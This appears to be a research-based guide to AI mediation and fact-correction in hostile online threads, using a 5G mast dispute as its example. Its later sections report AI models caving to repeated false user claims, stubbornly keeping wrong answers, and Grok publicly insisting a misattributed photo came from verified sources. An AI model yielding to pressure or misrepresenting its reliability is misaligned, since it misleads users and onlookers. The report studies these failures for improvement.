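Researchers tested the Habermas Machine with groups they had assembled, on questions they had vetted to avoid provoking offensive comments. Everyone answered the same question in private, and each round had a fixed end. In a hostile thread, people have already insulted each other in public, and some may want the fight to continue. New people can join after the others have agreed, so it isn't clear whose approval a group statement would need.

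Tessler and Evans's team acknowledges that participants could also misstate their opinions to influence the result, and a campaign group could do this with many accounts. A mediator could more realistically invite two or three of the people arguing into a private exchange and post a joint statement only if each of them approves it.

### Mediating a live conversation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that took part in live text discussions. In groups of three, 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes and then split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

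The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two sets of facilitator instructions with no facilitator at all. One version of the facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, while the other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions.

The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. A hostile thread has far more disagreement, but a facilitator might not be able to resolve it.

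The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one, than in groups with no facilitator. This analysis was exploratory, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more important. A bot summarising the mast thread could do the same by listing one person's wild suggestion beside the options that most residents are discussing.

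Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were no more evenly spread among them, and they sent slightly fewer, 14 per discussion instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three participants combined. In a public thread, that much text could bury the replies it was meant to help people understand.

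### Adding arguments that nobody has raised

A mediator can also widen a discussion without seeking agreement. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi built ArgumentBot to do this. They compiled a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare from a survey of 66 experts. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted a missing argument that began "Have you considered". Because the schedule was fixed, the bot didn't need a method for choosing when to step in.

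In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second, with 2,611 people, also tested whether knowing the bot was an AI made a difference.

| How the bot appeared in the second experiment | Average number of arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |
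| Ordinary participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |

The openly labelled AI moderator significantly increased the number of arguments each person mentioned. Its effect was somewhat smaller than the unlabelled moderator's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the bot had no significant effect when it appeared as a participant, labelled or not. An operator therefore has little reason to hide that a moderator is an AI.

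The gain is modest, given that the bot contributed three arguments to each discussion. Participants may have responded to some of those instead of thinking of new ones. The bot also didn't make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in most versions of it they also rated the discussion as less representative. In Parisi and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants felt more included, even though the facilitators hadn't made participation more equal. A mediator's effect on a discussion can differ from how participants feel about it.

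ArgumentBot also depends on a good list. If somebody adds "5G breaks DNA" because nobody has mentioned it yet, the bot will introduce a false claim into the discussion.

*Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a method called "Dynamic Deliberation," in which an AI writes possible consensus statements between rounds of discussion, participants vote on them, and the AI suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations and had more nuanced discussions, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. These results are encouraging for heated disputes, although the participants were using a platform designed for deliberation.

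### Working with one person in private

A rephrasing assistant helps a user word a reply before posting it. The man in the mast thread, for example, could use one to keep his point about safety but remove the word "idiot". Vuk and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which an AI suggested rewordings during online political discussions. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation and increased "democratic reciprocity", which roughly means respecting opponents' right to hold and express their views. A rephrasing assistant also needs less cooperation than mediation, because one person can use it without the other side's agreement.

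Practicing privately with a chatbot can also affect a later conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less, while those whose chatbot supported them used more agreeable language with the other person. An operator may therefore have to choose between challenging users and encouraging them to be friendly.

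People who have already posted something abusive are harder to help. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite such users to talk privately with a chatbot. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that did not talk with a chatbot. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete.

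The first group of users found the chatbot condescending and often became defensive, so the researchers changed their approach for the second.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the invitation | The comment that moderators had removed | How the user behaves on Reddit in general |
| Invited users who agreed | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

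The broader approach produced better conversations, but it may also have attracted people who were already more willing to reflect. The researchers didn't randomly assign users to the two waves, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the broader approach.

In the four weeks after the removed comment, users who had been offered a conversation didn't behave significantly better than the control group. Their comments were about as toxic, and moderators were about as likely to remove more of them. The study could have missed a small improvement because it divided 893 people among seven conditions. People who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

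Some of the Reddit users expressed regret and thanked the chatbot for its advice, but the study found no sign that they then posted more politely. This is a useful check on the experiments in which private conversations reduced people's self-reported conspiracy beliefs.

### Reluctance to take part

Some people will refuse AI mediation before trying it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising opinions or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three of the tasks as done by an AI and three as done by people.

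Respondents were less willing to join a discussion in which an AI did the task, by a small but clear margin of 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations). They also expected the discussion to be of lower quality. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance.

This is consistent with the finding that Parisi's participants liked their facilitators. They had tried the facilitators and were comparing them with having none, while the German participants were comparing an imagined AI with an imagined human. But a mediator in a thread needs people's consent before they have tried it. If those who distrust AI decline, a joint statement will represent only the people who were comfortable with an AI from the start. Hiding the AI would make this problem worse if anyone found out, so the operator should offer a human moderator as an alternative.

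### When a false claim becomes a viewpoint

The main danger of mediation is that a system looking for agreement will treat a false claim as one more opinion. In the mast thread, it might write, "Some residents believe the radiation damages DNA, others believe it is safe, and all of us want the council to take both views seriously." Everyone might approve this summary, but it creates false balance by presenting the two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

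This can happen even if the system doesn't favor falsehoods. Suppose the five residents compare two versions of the compromise, and one adds that the mast's radio waves can't break DNA directly. If three of them believe the waves can, and prefer the version without that sentence, that version wins by three votes to two and the compromise leaves out an accurate statement.

Tessler and Bakker's team acknowledges that the Habermas Machine can't check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements. Citizens' assemblies usually reduce this risk by hearing from experts before they deliberate, but the team left that stage out of its virtual assembly.

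Repeated summaries can also preserve a false claim. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes discussions among AI agents in which one agent deliberately introduced misinformation. When the false claim appeared early, only 12.6 percent of the discussions reached a final conclusion without it. A group of people might do better, particularly if one of them knows the subject. But a mediator that builds each summary on the previous one could repeat an error in the same way, and participants would keep seeing it in the mediator's apparently neutral words.

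### Combining mediation with a factual statement

An operator can reduce this risk by not putting factual claims to a vote. The system should check those claims first and publish the result, with sources, as a separate statement. Participants can challenge the statement with better evidence, but they can't remove a sentence because they dislike it. The mediator then works only on questions the evidence doesn't settle, and the operator checks each draft against the factual statement before anyone else sees it.

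| Part of the mast dispute | What the system does | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the radio waves break DNA directly | States that they don't and links to the evidence | Physics |
| Whether 5G is "proven to be completely safe" | States that this is too strong and explains what research has found | Health research |
| Whether this mast meets the exposure limits | Points out that nobody has posted measurements and asks which ones both sides would accept | A measurement or the company's calculations |
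| Whether a mast belongs beside a playground | Restates each side's reasons and asks whether it has understood them | The residents and the planning authorities |

The factual statement should come before the mediation. If the mother agrees to a compromise because she thinks it protects her child's DNA, she may feel tricked when the correction comes later. She might still want the mast elsewhere after reading the evidence, and the mediator can then help her explain why without relying on the false claim.

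She should also be able to reject the mediator's account of her views. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on critics of the Habermas Machine to make a similar argument, that people need to be able to trace, challenge and change how a system represents them. If the mediator writes that she is "worried about radiation" when her main complaint is that the council never consulted anyone, the statement will miss her point even if everyone else accepts it.

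Someone may not accept a bot as a neutral mediator just after it has told him he is wrong. The operator can separate the two tasks, for example by putting the factual statement in a Community Note and leaving the mediation to a moderator. The German survey offers some support for having an AI check the facts and a person mediate. Respondents were noticeably warier of an AI that summarised opinions or organised arguments, but they rated AI fact-checking about the same as fact-checking by people.

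## Wording a correction that is neutral and respectful

The mother in the mast thread has spent an hour reading insults, and the man who called her an idiot wants the assistant to back him up. Both will look for signs in the assistant's reply that it has taken a side. The operator can't control how they read it, but can remove wording that gives either of them good reason to complain.

### What neutrality requires when one side is wrong

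A neutral assistant applies the same standard of evidence to each side and reports the results, even when the verdicts differ. In the mast thread, the mother's claim that the radiation breaks DNA was wrong, and the man's claim that 5G is "proven to be completely safe" was too strong. If the assistant softened its verdict on her claim so that both people received similar criticism, it would be holding him to a stricter standard than her.

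The same standard rules out a verdict on anybody's motives, and the choice of site isn't the assistant's to make.

An operator can check a draft for neutrality by swapping the sides. Suppose a father had posted that 5G is completely safe, and a woman had called him an idiot and told him that 5G breaks DNA. Every statement about the science should stay the same. If the tone becomes gentler or sharper, the operator should rewrite the draft.

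A correction can be neutral without false balance. Cheon (2026) points out in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that treating settled science as an open debate makes people less aware that scientists agree. An LLM might do this to please a user who sounds doubtful, but none of the three small open models Cheon tested on climate change, vaccines and evolution did. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. On vaccines, however, its rebuttals of myths became slightly less assertive. A model that is firm about climate change may be less firm about 5G, so the operator has to test each subject separately.

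Loaded words can also change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten LLMs on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Swapping one contested term for another, without changing the underlying question, reversed the side the answer supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed ones. The system should therefore change a user's "radiation tower" to "5G mast" before it answers.

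Neutral words can also make readers more receptive. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that conservatives found headlines less biased and more trustworthy after LLMs reworded them. But the LLMs overestimated how well this worked, so people from both sides should review an assistant's wording.

### Approval from both sides

For questions of value, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose judging an answer's neutrality by who approves of it. They start with the answers that nobody could improve for one side without making them worse for the other, which economists call the Pareto frontier. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval:

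gap = |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, from 0 to 1. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. The table shows some of the averages across all the issues.

| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
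| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The gap was as small for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the default answers less, so a small gap isn't enough by itself. The balanced answers were the most neutral by this definition on 60 percent of the issues. Each side's approval of them was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of answers that argued its own case.

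This would be a good way to write about where the mast should go, but a bad way to decide whether radio waves break DNA, because the answer with the most even approval might be that opinions differ. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

Some participants disliked balance even on policy questions. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Another participant objected to an answer on birthright citizenship for a different reason: it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". An operator can avoid that complaint by deleting such phrases, but can do little about objections to balance itself.

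### When readers think the AI is biased

A carefully worded correction can still fail if readers think the assistant belongs to the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a survey experiment run between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They spent three rounds discussing one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The researchers told the model to persuade participants of the view most academic economists hold, without making anything up.

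Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens.

| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| A general warning that AI can be biased | Not clearly different from no information |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning, plus facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 |

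The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent). Of the people who saw no warning, 34.4 percent abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the strongest one. The warnings reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, which suggests they were defending their side, not ignoring the chatbot.

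The general warning barely reduced persuasion, so an assistant can probably admit that it makes mistakes without losing much influence. Persuasion fell more when people were given a reason to think that the AI's mistakes favour the other party. An assistant could give that impression by using one camp's vocabulary or citing only the outlets that camp reads. Still, even the strongest warning left most of the persuasive effect intact. The experiment covered only a single short, private conversation, and people might be more defensive in front of an audience.

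He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, found less of a problem. They built two fact-checking bots, one with a left-leaning outlook and left-leaning sources, the other with a right-leaning outlook and right-leaning sources. In two experiments, 705 Americans questioned the bots about political headlines and rated their trust in each headline before and after on a five-point scale.

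When the bots gave correct verdicts, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in one experiment and 1.09 in the other, while trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. A bot that seemed politically distant reduced trust in false headlines just as much. Its only disadvantage was in the first experiment, where it was slightly worse at raising trust in true headlines that favoured the other side.

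The two studies are compatible. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the chatbot might be biased against their party, then had it attack a belief they held. He et al. showed people which outlets each bot used but never told them it was biased, and the researchers chose the headlines. A visible political leaning may therefore do less harm than an explicit accusation of bias, though Grok's name already divides readers by party. Someone in a hostile thread is quite likely to make such an accusation.

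Wrong answers reduced trust in the bot far more than political distance did. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it, and polite wording can't make up for that loss.

The bots also had to begin with a verdict, and one option was "Unverifiable". That verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, by 0.49 and 0.66 points, but its effect on true headlines was inconsistent. The older ChatGPT's vague openings, such as "It is possible that", seemed to raise belief in false headlines. An assistant that has to post that it doesn't know should therefore probably say so in the first few words.

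### Perceived slant and developers' tests

People often suspect AI models of political bias. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 LLMs to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Many Democrats saw the slant too. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Stray and colleagues tested newer models and found that the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama still pleased the liberal side more on average, while the direction of Grok's lean varied by issue.

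Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political positions. Another model judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. In November 2025, scores ranged from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5.

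A high score on this test is consistent with the surveys, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still answer a plain question in a way that liberals prefer. The graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

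The test would also need to change for factual disputes, because equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that 5G breaks DNA would clearly be false balance. An operator could instead give the assistant pairs of posts, one from each side, that contain errors of similar size, and check that it corrects both with the same firmness and courtesy.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that is closer to what goes wrong in a thread. Using about 500 prompts, it looks for five kinds of bias:

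- dismissing the user's view beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of answers to charged prompts. Almost everything in a hostile thread is charged, so an operator should test the assistant on real threads with the insults left in.

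### How a correction becomes condescending

Scare quotes can make an accurate answer insulting. One explanation comes from the linguists Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, which divides face, a person's standing before others, into the wish for approval and the wish to be free from interference. A public correction threatens both because it shows onlookers that the mother got something wrong and pressures her to respond.

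Brown and Levinson proposed that the weight of such a threat, W, is a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers that kind of act. The terms have no units, and none accounts for an audience. But their sum, the weight, helps explain why a close friend can tell the mother "you've got that wrong" over coffee, while the same words from a stranger's bot may feel like an attack. The theory predicts that speakers will soften their words more as the weight increases.

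Softening a correction can offend if it implies that the writer ranks above the reader. In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) describe condescension as a speaker presuming higher status and a listener rejecting that presumption. Condescension needn't sound negative and may include insincere praise, and people often do it without noticing. An assistant that compliments the mother before correcting her is behaving like her teacher, which she didn't ask it to be.

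| Mark | Example | Why it can grate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the reader | "I can see that you're anxious about your children" | It treats her claim as a symptom | Discuss the claim |
| Praise before the correction | "What a thoughtful point!" | It sounds like a teacher marking homework, and the reader can tell that a "but" is coming | Name something specific that she has right |
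| Explaining what nobody asked | "DNA is the molecule that carries our genes" | It assumes she doesn't know | Start at the point in dispute |
| "Actually" | "Actually, 5G is harmless" | It suggests that she should have known | Delete the word |

The evidence for these marks varies. Wang and Potts mention insincere praise. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found in 2013 that people rated requests between Wikipedia editors as less polite when they contained expressions from a group that included "in fact" and "actually". The case for diagnosis and unwanted explanation comes from the theory, since in both the speaker presumes to know the reader's mind or education better than the reader does. None of the marks is offensive in every setting.

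Context also helps software detect condescension. Wang and Potts collected Reddit replies that quoted part of a comment and appeared to call it condescending. Crowd workers labelled 4,992 of the examples, and 65.2 percent counted as real cases. They then trained classifiers and tested them on data with twenty ordinary comments for each condescending one. The best classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.65 when given only the quoted words and 0.68 when also given the text before them.

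The gain is small but fits the theory. A sentence that is friendly between friends can be condescending when a customer says it to a shop assistant. Anyone who uses a model to screen drafts should therefore give it the whole thread. A filter for abusive language isn't a substitute. *Xu at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) notes that most research on harmful language has dealt with more explicit forms, such as hate speech, and "What a thoughtful point!" would pass any filter built for those, even when it is condescending.

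### The parts of a correction

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), the best-known source of advice on structure, recommends stating the fact, warning readers about the myth and mentioning it once, explaining how it misleads, and then repeating the fact. The 2011 edition put much more emphasis on the risk that corrections backfire. Later experiments have mostly supported the newer edition's lower level of concern.

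The advice to put the fact first now looks less important than it did. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared corrections that began with the fact and corrections that began with the myth. The order made little difference as long as the correction contained the key information. Cook and Lewandowsky worked on both this study and the handbook that gave the advice.

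Putting the fact first in a thread is still useful because an onlooker who reads only one line gets the answer.

The advice to replace the false explanation has stronger support. Skeptical Science, a website Cook founded, cites a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert. People in the study read early reports of a warehouse fire that mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, then a later report that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the cylinders, but fewer did when the correction gave another cause, such as arson. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) discusses one possible reason, that people can store a false claim and its correction separately in memory and later recall only the claim.

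In the mast thread, the correction needs to replace the mother's reason for thinking that radiation breaks DNA. The word "radiation" covers both X-rays, which can break DNA directly, and radio waves, which can't. Explaining this shows how a sensible person could make the mistake, so it is also kinder than just saying "false".

A good explanation can be short. Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020) tested refutations of no more than 140 characters. A week later, these had reduced belief in false claims more than a simple "false" label had, though there was no clear difference after one day. In a review of earlier research, Ecker and colleagues also conclude that explanations and added detail can make fact-checks more effective, but that the design of a fact-check matters only a little. The long private conversations with LLMs had bigger effects, but few onlookers would read several hundred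 words in a reply.

Detailed explanations may have less effect on the person being corrected. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) corrected 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story, varying whether the correction was direct or hedged and whether its explanation was simple or detailed. Neither choice much affected whether people said they would reply or whether they accepted the correction. An operator therefore has little reason to weaken a well-supported statement with "I might be wrong, but".

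Tone may also matter less to onlookers' beliefs than most people expect. In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed people a false claim about raw milk and replies correcting it in a neutral, affirming or uncivil tone. All three tones reduced false beliefs by similar amounts, so an operator shouldn't promise that a courteous bot will persuade more onlookers than a rude one.

The better reasons for courtesy are that a rude reply gives the man in the mast thread another insult to quote, and that condescension can end a conversation, as Wang and Potts warn. Community Notes raters also value neutral wording, so a rude note is less likely to appear. Empathy has similar limits. A kind sentence may keep the mother reading, but the reply still needs evidence to correct the error. In the private conversations about conspiracy theories, the model stopped changing minds once it had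 to argue without factual counterevidence.

The choice of source depends on what each side already suspects. The mother thinks the phone company is paying the council, so a link to a phone company's page would be useless to her even if the page were accurate. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, people could choose a bot, and 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Despite this preference, the bots worked across party lines, so it makes sense to cite an authoritative body with no stake in the dispute rather than look for an outlet that matches the reader's politics.

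### Three replies to the mast thread

An onlooker has tagged the assistant under the mother's post and asked, "Is this true?" A blunt reply might read:

> That is false. 5G is non-ionising, so it cannot harm anyone's DNA. This is basic physics. Scaring other parents with debunked myths doesn't protect children.

The first word helps onlookers, but the next sentence overstates the physics, since photon energy can't rule out every indirect effect. "Basic physics" implies that the mother is ignorant, and the last sentence accuses her of scaring people. The reply also leaves "proven to be completely safe" unchallenged. The man who called her an idiot could post an unedited screenshot of it to support his side.

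A flattering reply has different faults:

> What a thoughtful question! It's completely understandable that you're anxious as a mum. There are strong views on both sides of this debate. DNA is the molecule that carries our genes, and actually, many experts believe 5G is safe. It's always worth doing your own research!

This reply contains all four marks of condescension. It also addresses the mother, although the onlooker asked the question. The third sentence creates false balance, and "many experts believe" presents a calculation that anyone can repeat as a matter of opinion. The reply leaves readers unsure whether radio waves break DNA.

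The recommended reply is longer than the other two, but it answers the question in its first sentence:

> Radio waves from a 5G mast can't break DNA directly (IEEE, "Radiofrequency Safety"). Some radiation, including X-rays and ultraviolet light, can damage it. But at 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, each photon has about 1/200,000 of the energy needed to break a typical chemical bond. This rules out one kind of harm but doesn't prove that 5G is completely safe. Where the mast should go is a separate question for the residents and the planning authorities.

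| Line | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "Radio waves from a 5G mast can't break DNA directly" | Somebody who reads only this line gets the answer. It is about the claim and doesn't mention the mother. "Directly" keeps it within what the physics shows. |
| The link to IEEE | Readers can check the statement without trusting the assistant. |
| "Some radiation can damage it, including X-rays and ultraviolet light" | This credits what the mother has right and explains where the mistake comes from, without praising her. |
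| "each photon has about 1/200,000 of the energy needed" | The number shows that the claim isn't a near miss. The operator should recalculate it if the mast uses another frequency. |
| "This rules out one kind of harm" | This tells readers how far the correction goes. |
| "It doesn't prove that 5G is completely safe" | The man's claim has to meet the same standard of evidence, so he can't use the reply as proof. |
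| "Where the mast should go is a separate question" | The mother can accept the correction and still oppose the site. |

The IEEE page supports the statement about chemical bonds, but the fraction comes from the photon calculation, so the link belongs after the first sentence. The mother may think an engineering body is too close to the phone industry, so the operator could add a page from a public health agency, preferably a British one, if it covers the same point.

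The reply leaves out her forecast that half the class will have cancer in ten years, although it is the more frightening claim and some onlookers will want an answer to it. She based the forecast on her claim about DNA damage, and a second correction would make the reply longer and feel more like an attack. If anyone asks about cancer, the assistant can answer separately.

The correction also leaves out the word "idiot". If the assistant rebuked the man, users in the thread would start arguing about whether a bot may tell people off. Quoting the insult would repeat it to everyone who came only for the answer. Moderators can deal with the insult under the forum's rules.

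## Responding to pushback, new claims and one's own errors

People can respond to the correction about the mast, however carefully an operator words it. The mother may post a document, the man may demand that the assistant call her a liar, and someone else may switch from DNA to the claim that 5G kills bees. Most experiments on corrections stop after one false claim and one reply to it, before anyone responds to the correction.

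### When a second false claim appears

Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) tested a longer exchange in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*. They randomly assigned 1,576 American parents to seven groups. None of the parents had children who were fully vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Six groups read an invented Reddit-style thread in which somebody claimed that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases.

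Two of these groups saw only that claim and a correction from either an account labelled "AI_checker" or an ordinary user. In the other four, a new user replied that her children weren't having sex, so they didn't need the vaccine. Parents then rated both claims on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more accurate beliefs.

| What parents saw | Accuracy on first claim | Accuracy on second claim |
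|---|---|---|
| No thread | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| First claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | – |
| First claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | – |
| Second claim added, with no correction | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Second claim added, bot repeats its first correction | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Second claim added, bot answers it directly | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Second claim added, a user answers it directly | 3.50 | 3.61 |

When the thread contained only one false claim, the bot's correction left parents with more accurate beliefs than parents who saw no thread (p = 0.04), and the user's correction didn't. But the bot and user groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that bots correct better than people. Comparing either group with parents who saw no thread is also a demanding test, because those parents hadn't seen the false claim. A correction that only undid the claim's harm would have made readers'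 beliefs as accurate as theirs, not more accurate.

Once the second claim appeared, further corrections made no detectable difference to belief in either claim, even when they addressed the new one. One reason may be that the second claim did little harm, since parents who read it uncorrected scored 3.60 and parents who saw no thread scored 3.58. It's unclear whether the benefit of the first correction lasted. Parents who saw a second correction were still 0.16 to 0.24 points more accurate about the first claim than parents who saw no thread, but this difference was no longer statistically significant. Attitudes to the vaccine didn't change in any group.

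Only 46 to 60 percent of the parents correctly recalled who had made the first correction, and 37 to 49 percent recalled who had made the second. A label that half the readers miss can't affect their trust much. The experiment covered a single vaccine, and probably few of the parents used Reddit. Still, it gives an operator little reason to have a bot respond to every new claim for the benefit of onlookers.

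### Giving way and digging in

An assistant can respond badly to pushback by adopting a user's answer when the user has given no good reason for it (sycophancy), or by keeping its first answer when new evidence supports a different one (stubbornness).

Models give in more often the longer a user keeps challenging them. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM play a confident user who never accepts a correction. This simulated user challenged four commercial models on 100 questions that each assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model ended up asserting the false claim. Turn 5 comes after four challenges.

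| Model | Didn't state the fact at first | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 |

Emotional appeals seemed to work best. Models weakened their position after 44 percent of emotional appeals, compared with 22 percent of plain disagreements, although the simulated user chose when to use each tactic. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct fact in at least half of the collapses. Better sources wouldn't have helped these models much, because they already had the answer. Few people would argue with one bot for 25 turns, but in a hostile thread new people can take over when others get tired.

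Other models tend to keep their answers when challenged, even wrong ones. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five LLMs maths problems and then questioned their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99 percent of its right answers, but also about 72 percent of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70 percent of its wrong answers but abandoned 31 to 43 percent of its right ones. Both models are now old, and the challenges contained no evidence. But newer models also sometimes repeat answers that evidence has ruled out. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), four leading models answering questions about videos did so in 14.7 to 29.4 percent of the turns in which a new clue contradicted their answer.

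Grok has defended errors in public. In August 2025 it wrongly said a photo of a malnourished girl in Gaza was from Yemen. When users challenged it, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources," according to Al-Monitor (2025). It later admitted the error, then repeated it the next day. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes a similar case from September 2026, in which Grok repeatedly called an altered photo authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it.

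### Why firmness isn't enough

A model that resists pressure may also resist good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the trustworthy source's 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. The suggestion was correct in half of these questions, so Opus 5 rejected many correct answers.

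Training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues trained a small Llama model to keep its correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, this cut unjustified reversals by 33 percentage points, but it also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. The trade-off isn't inevitable. On the image questions in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely as Gemini 3.8 Flash but accepted far more valid corrections.

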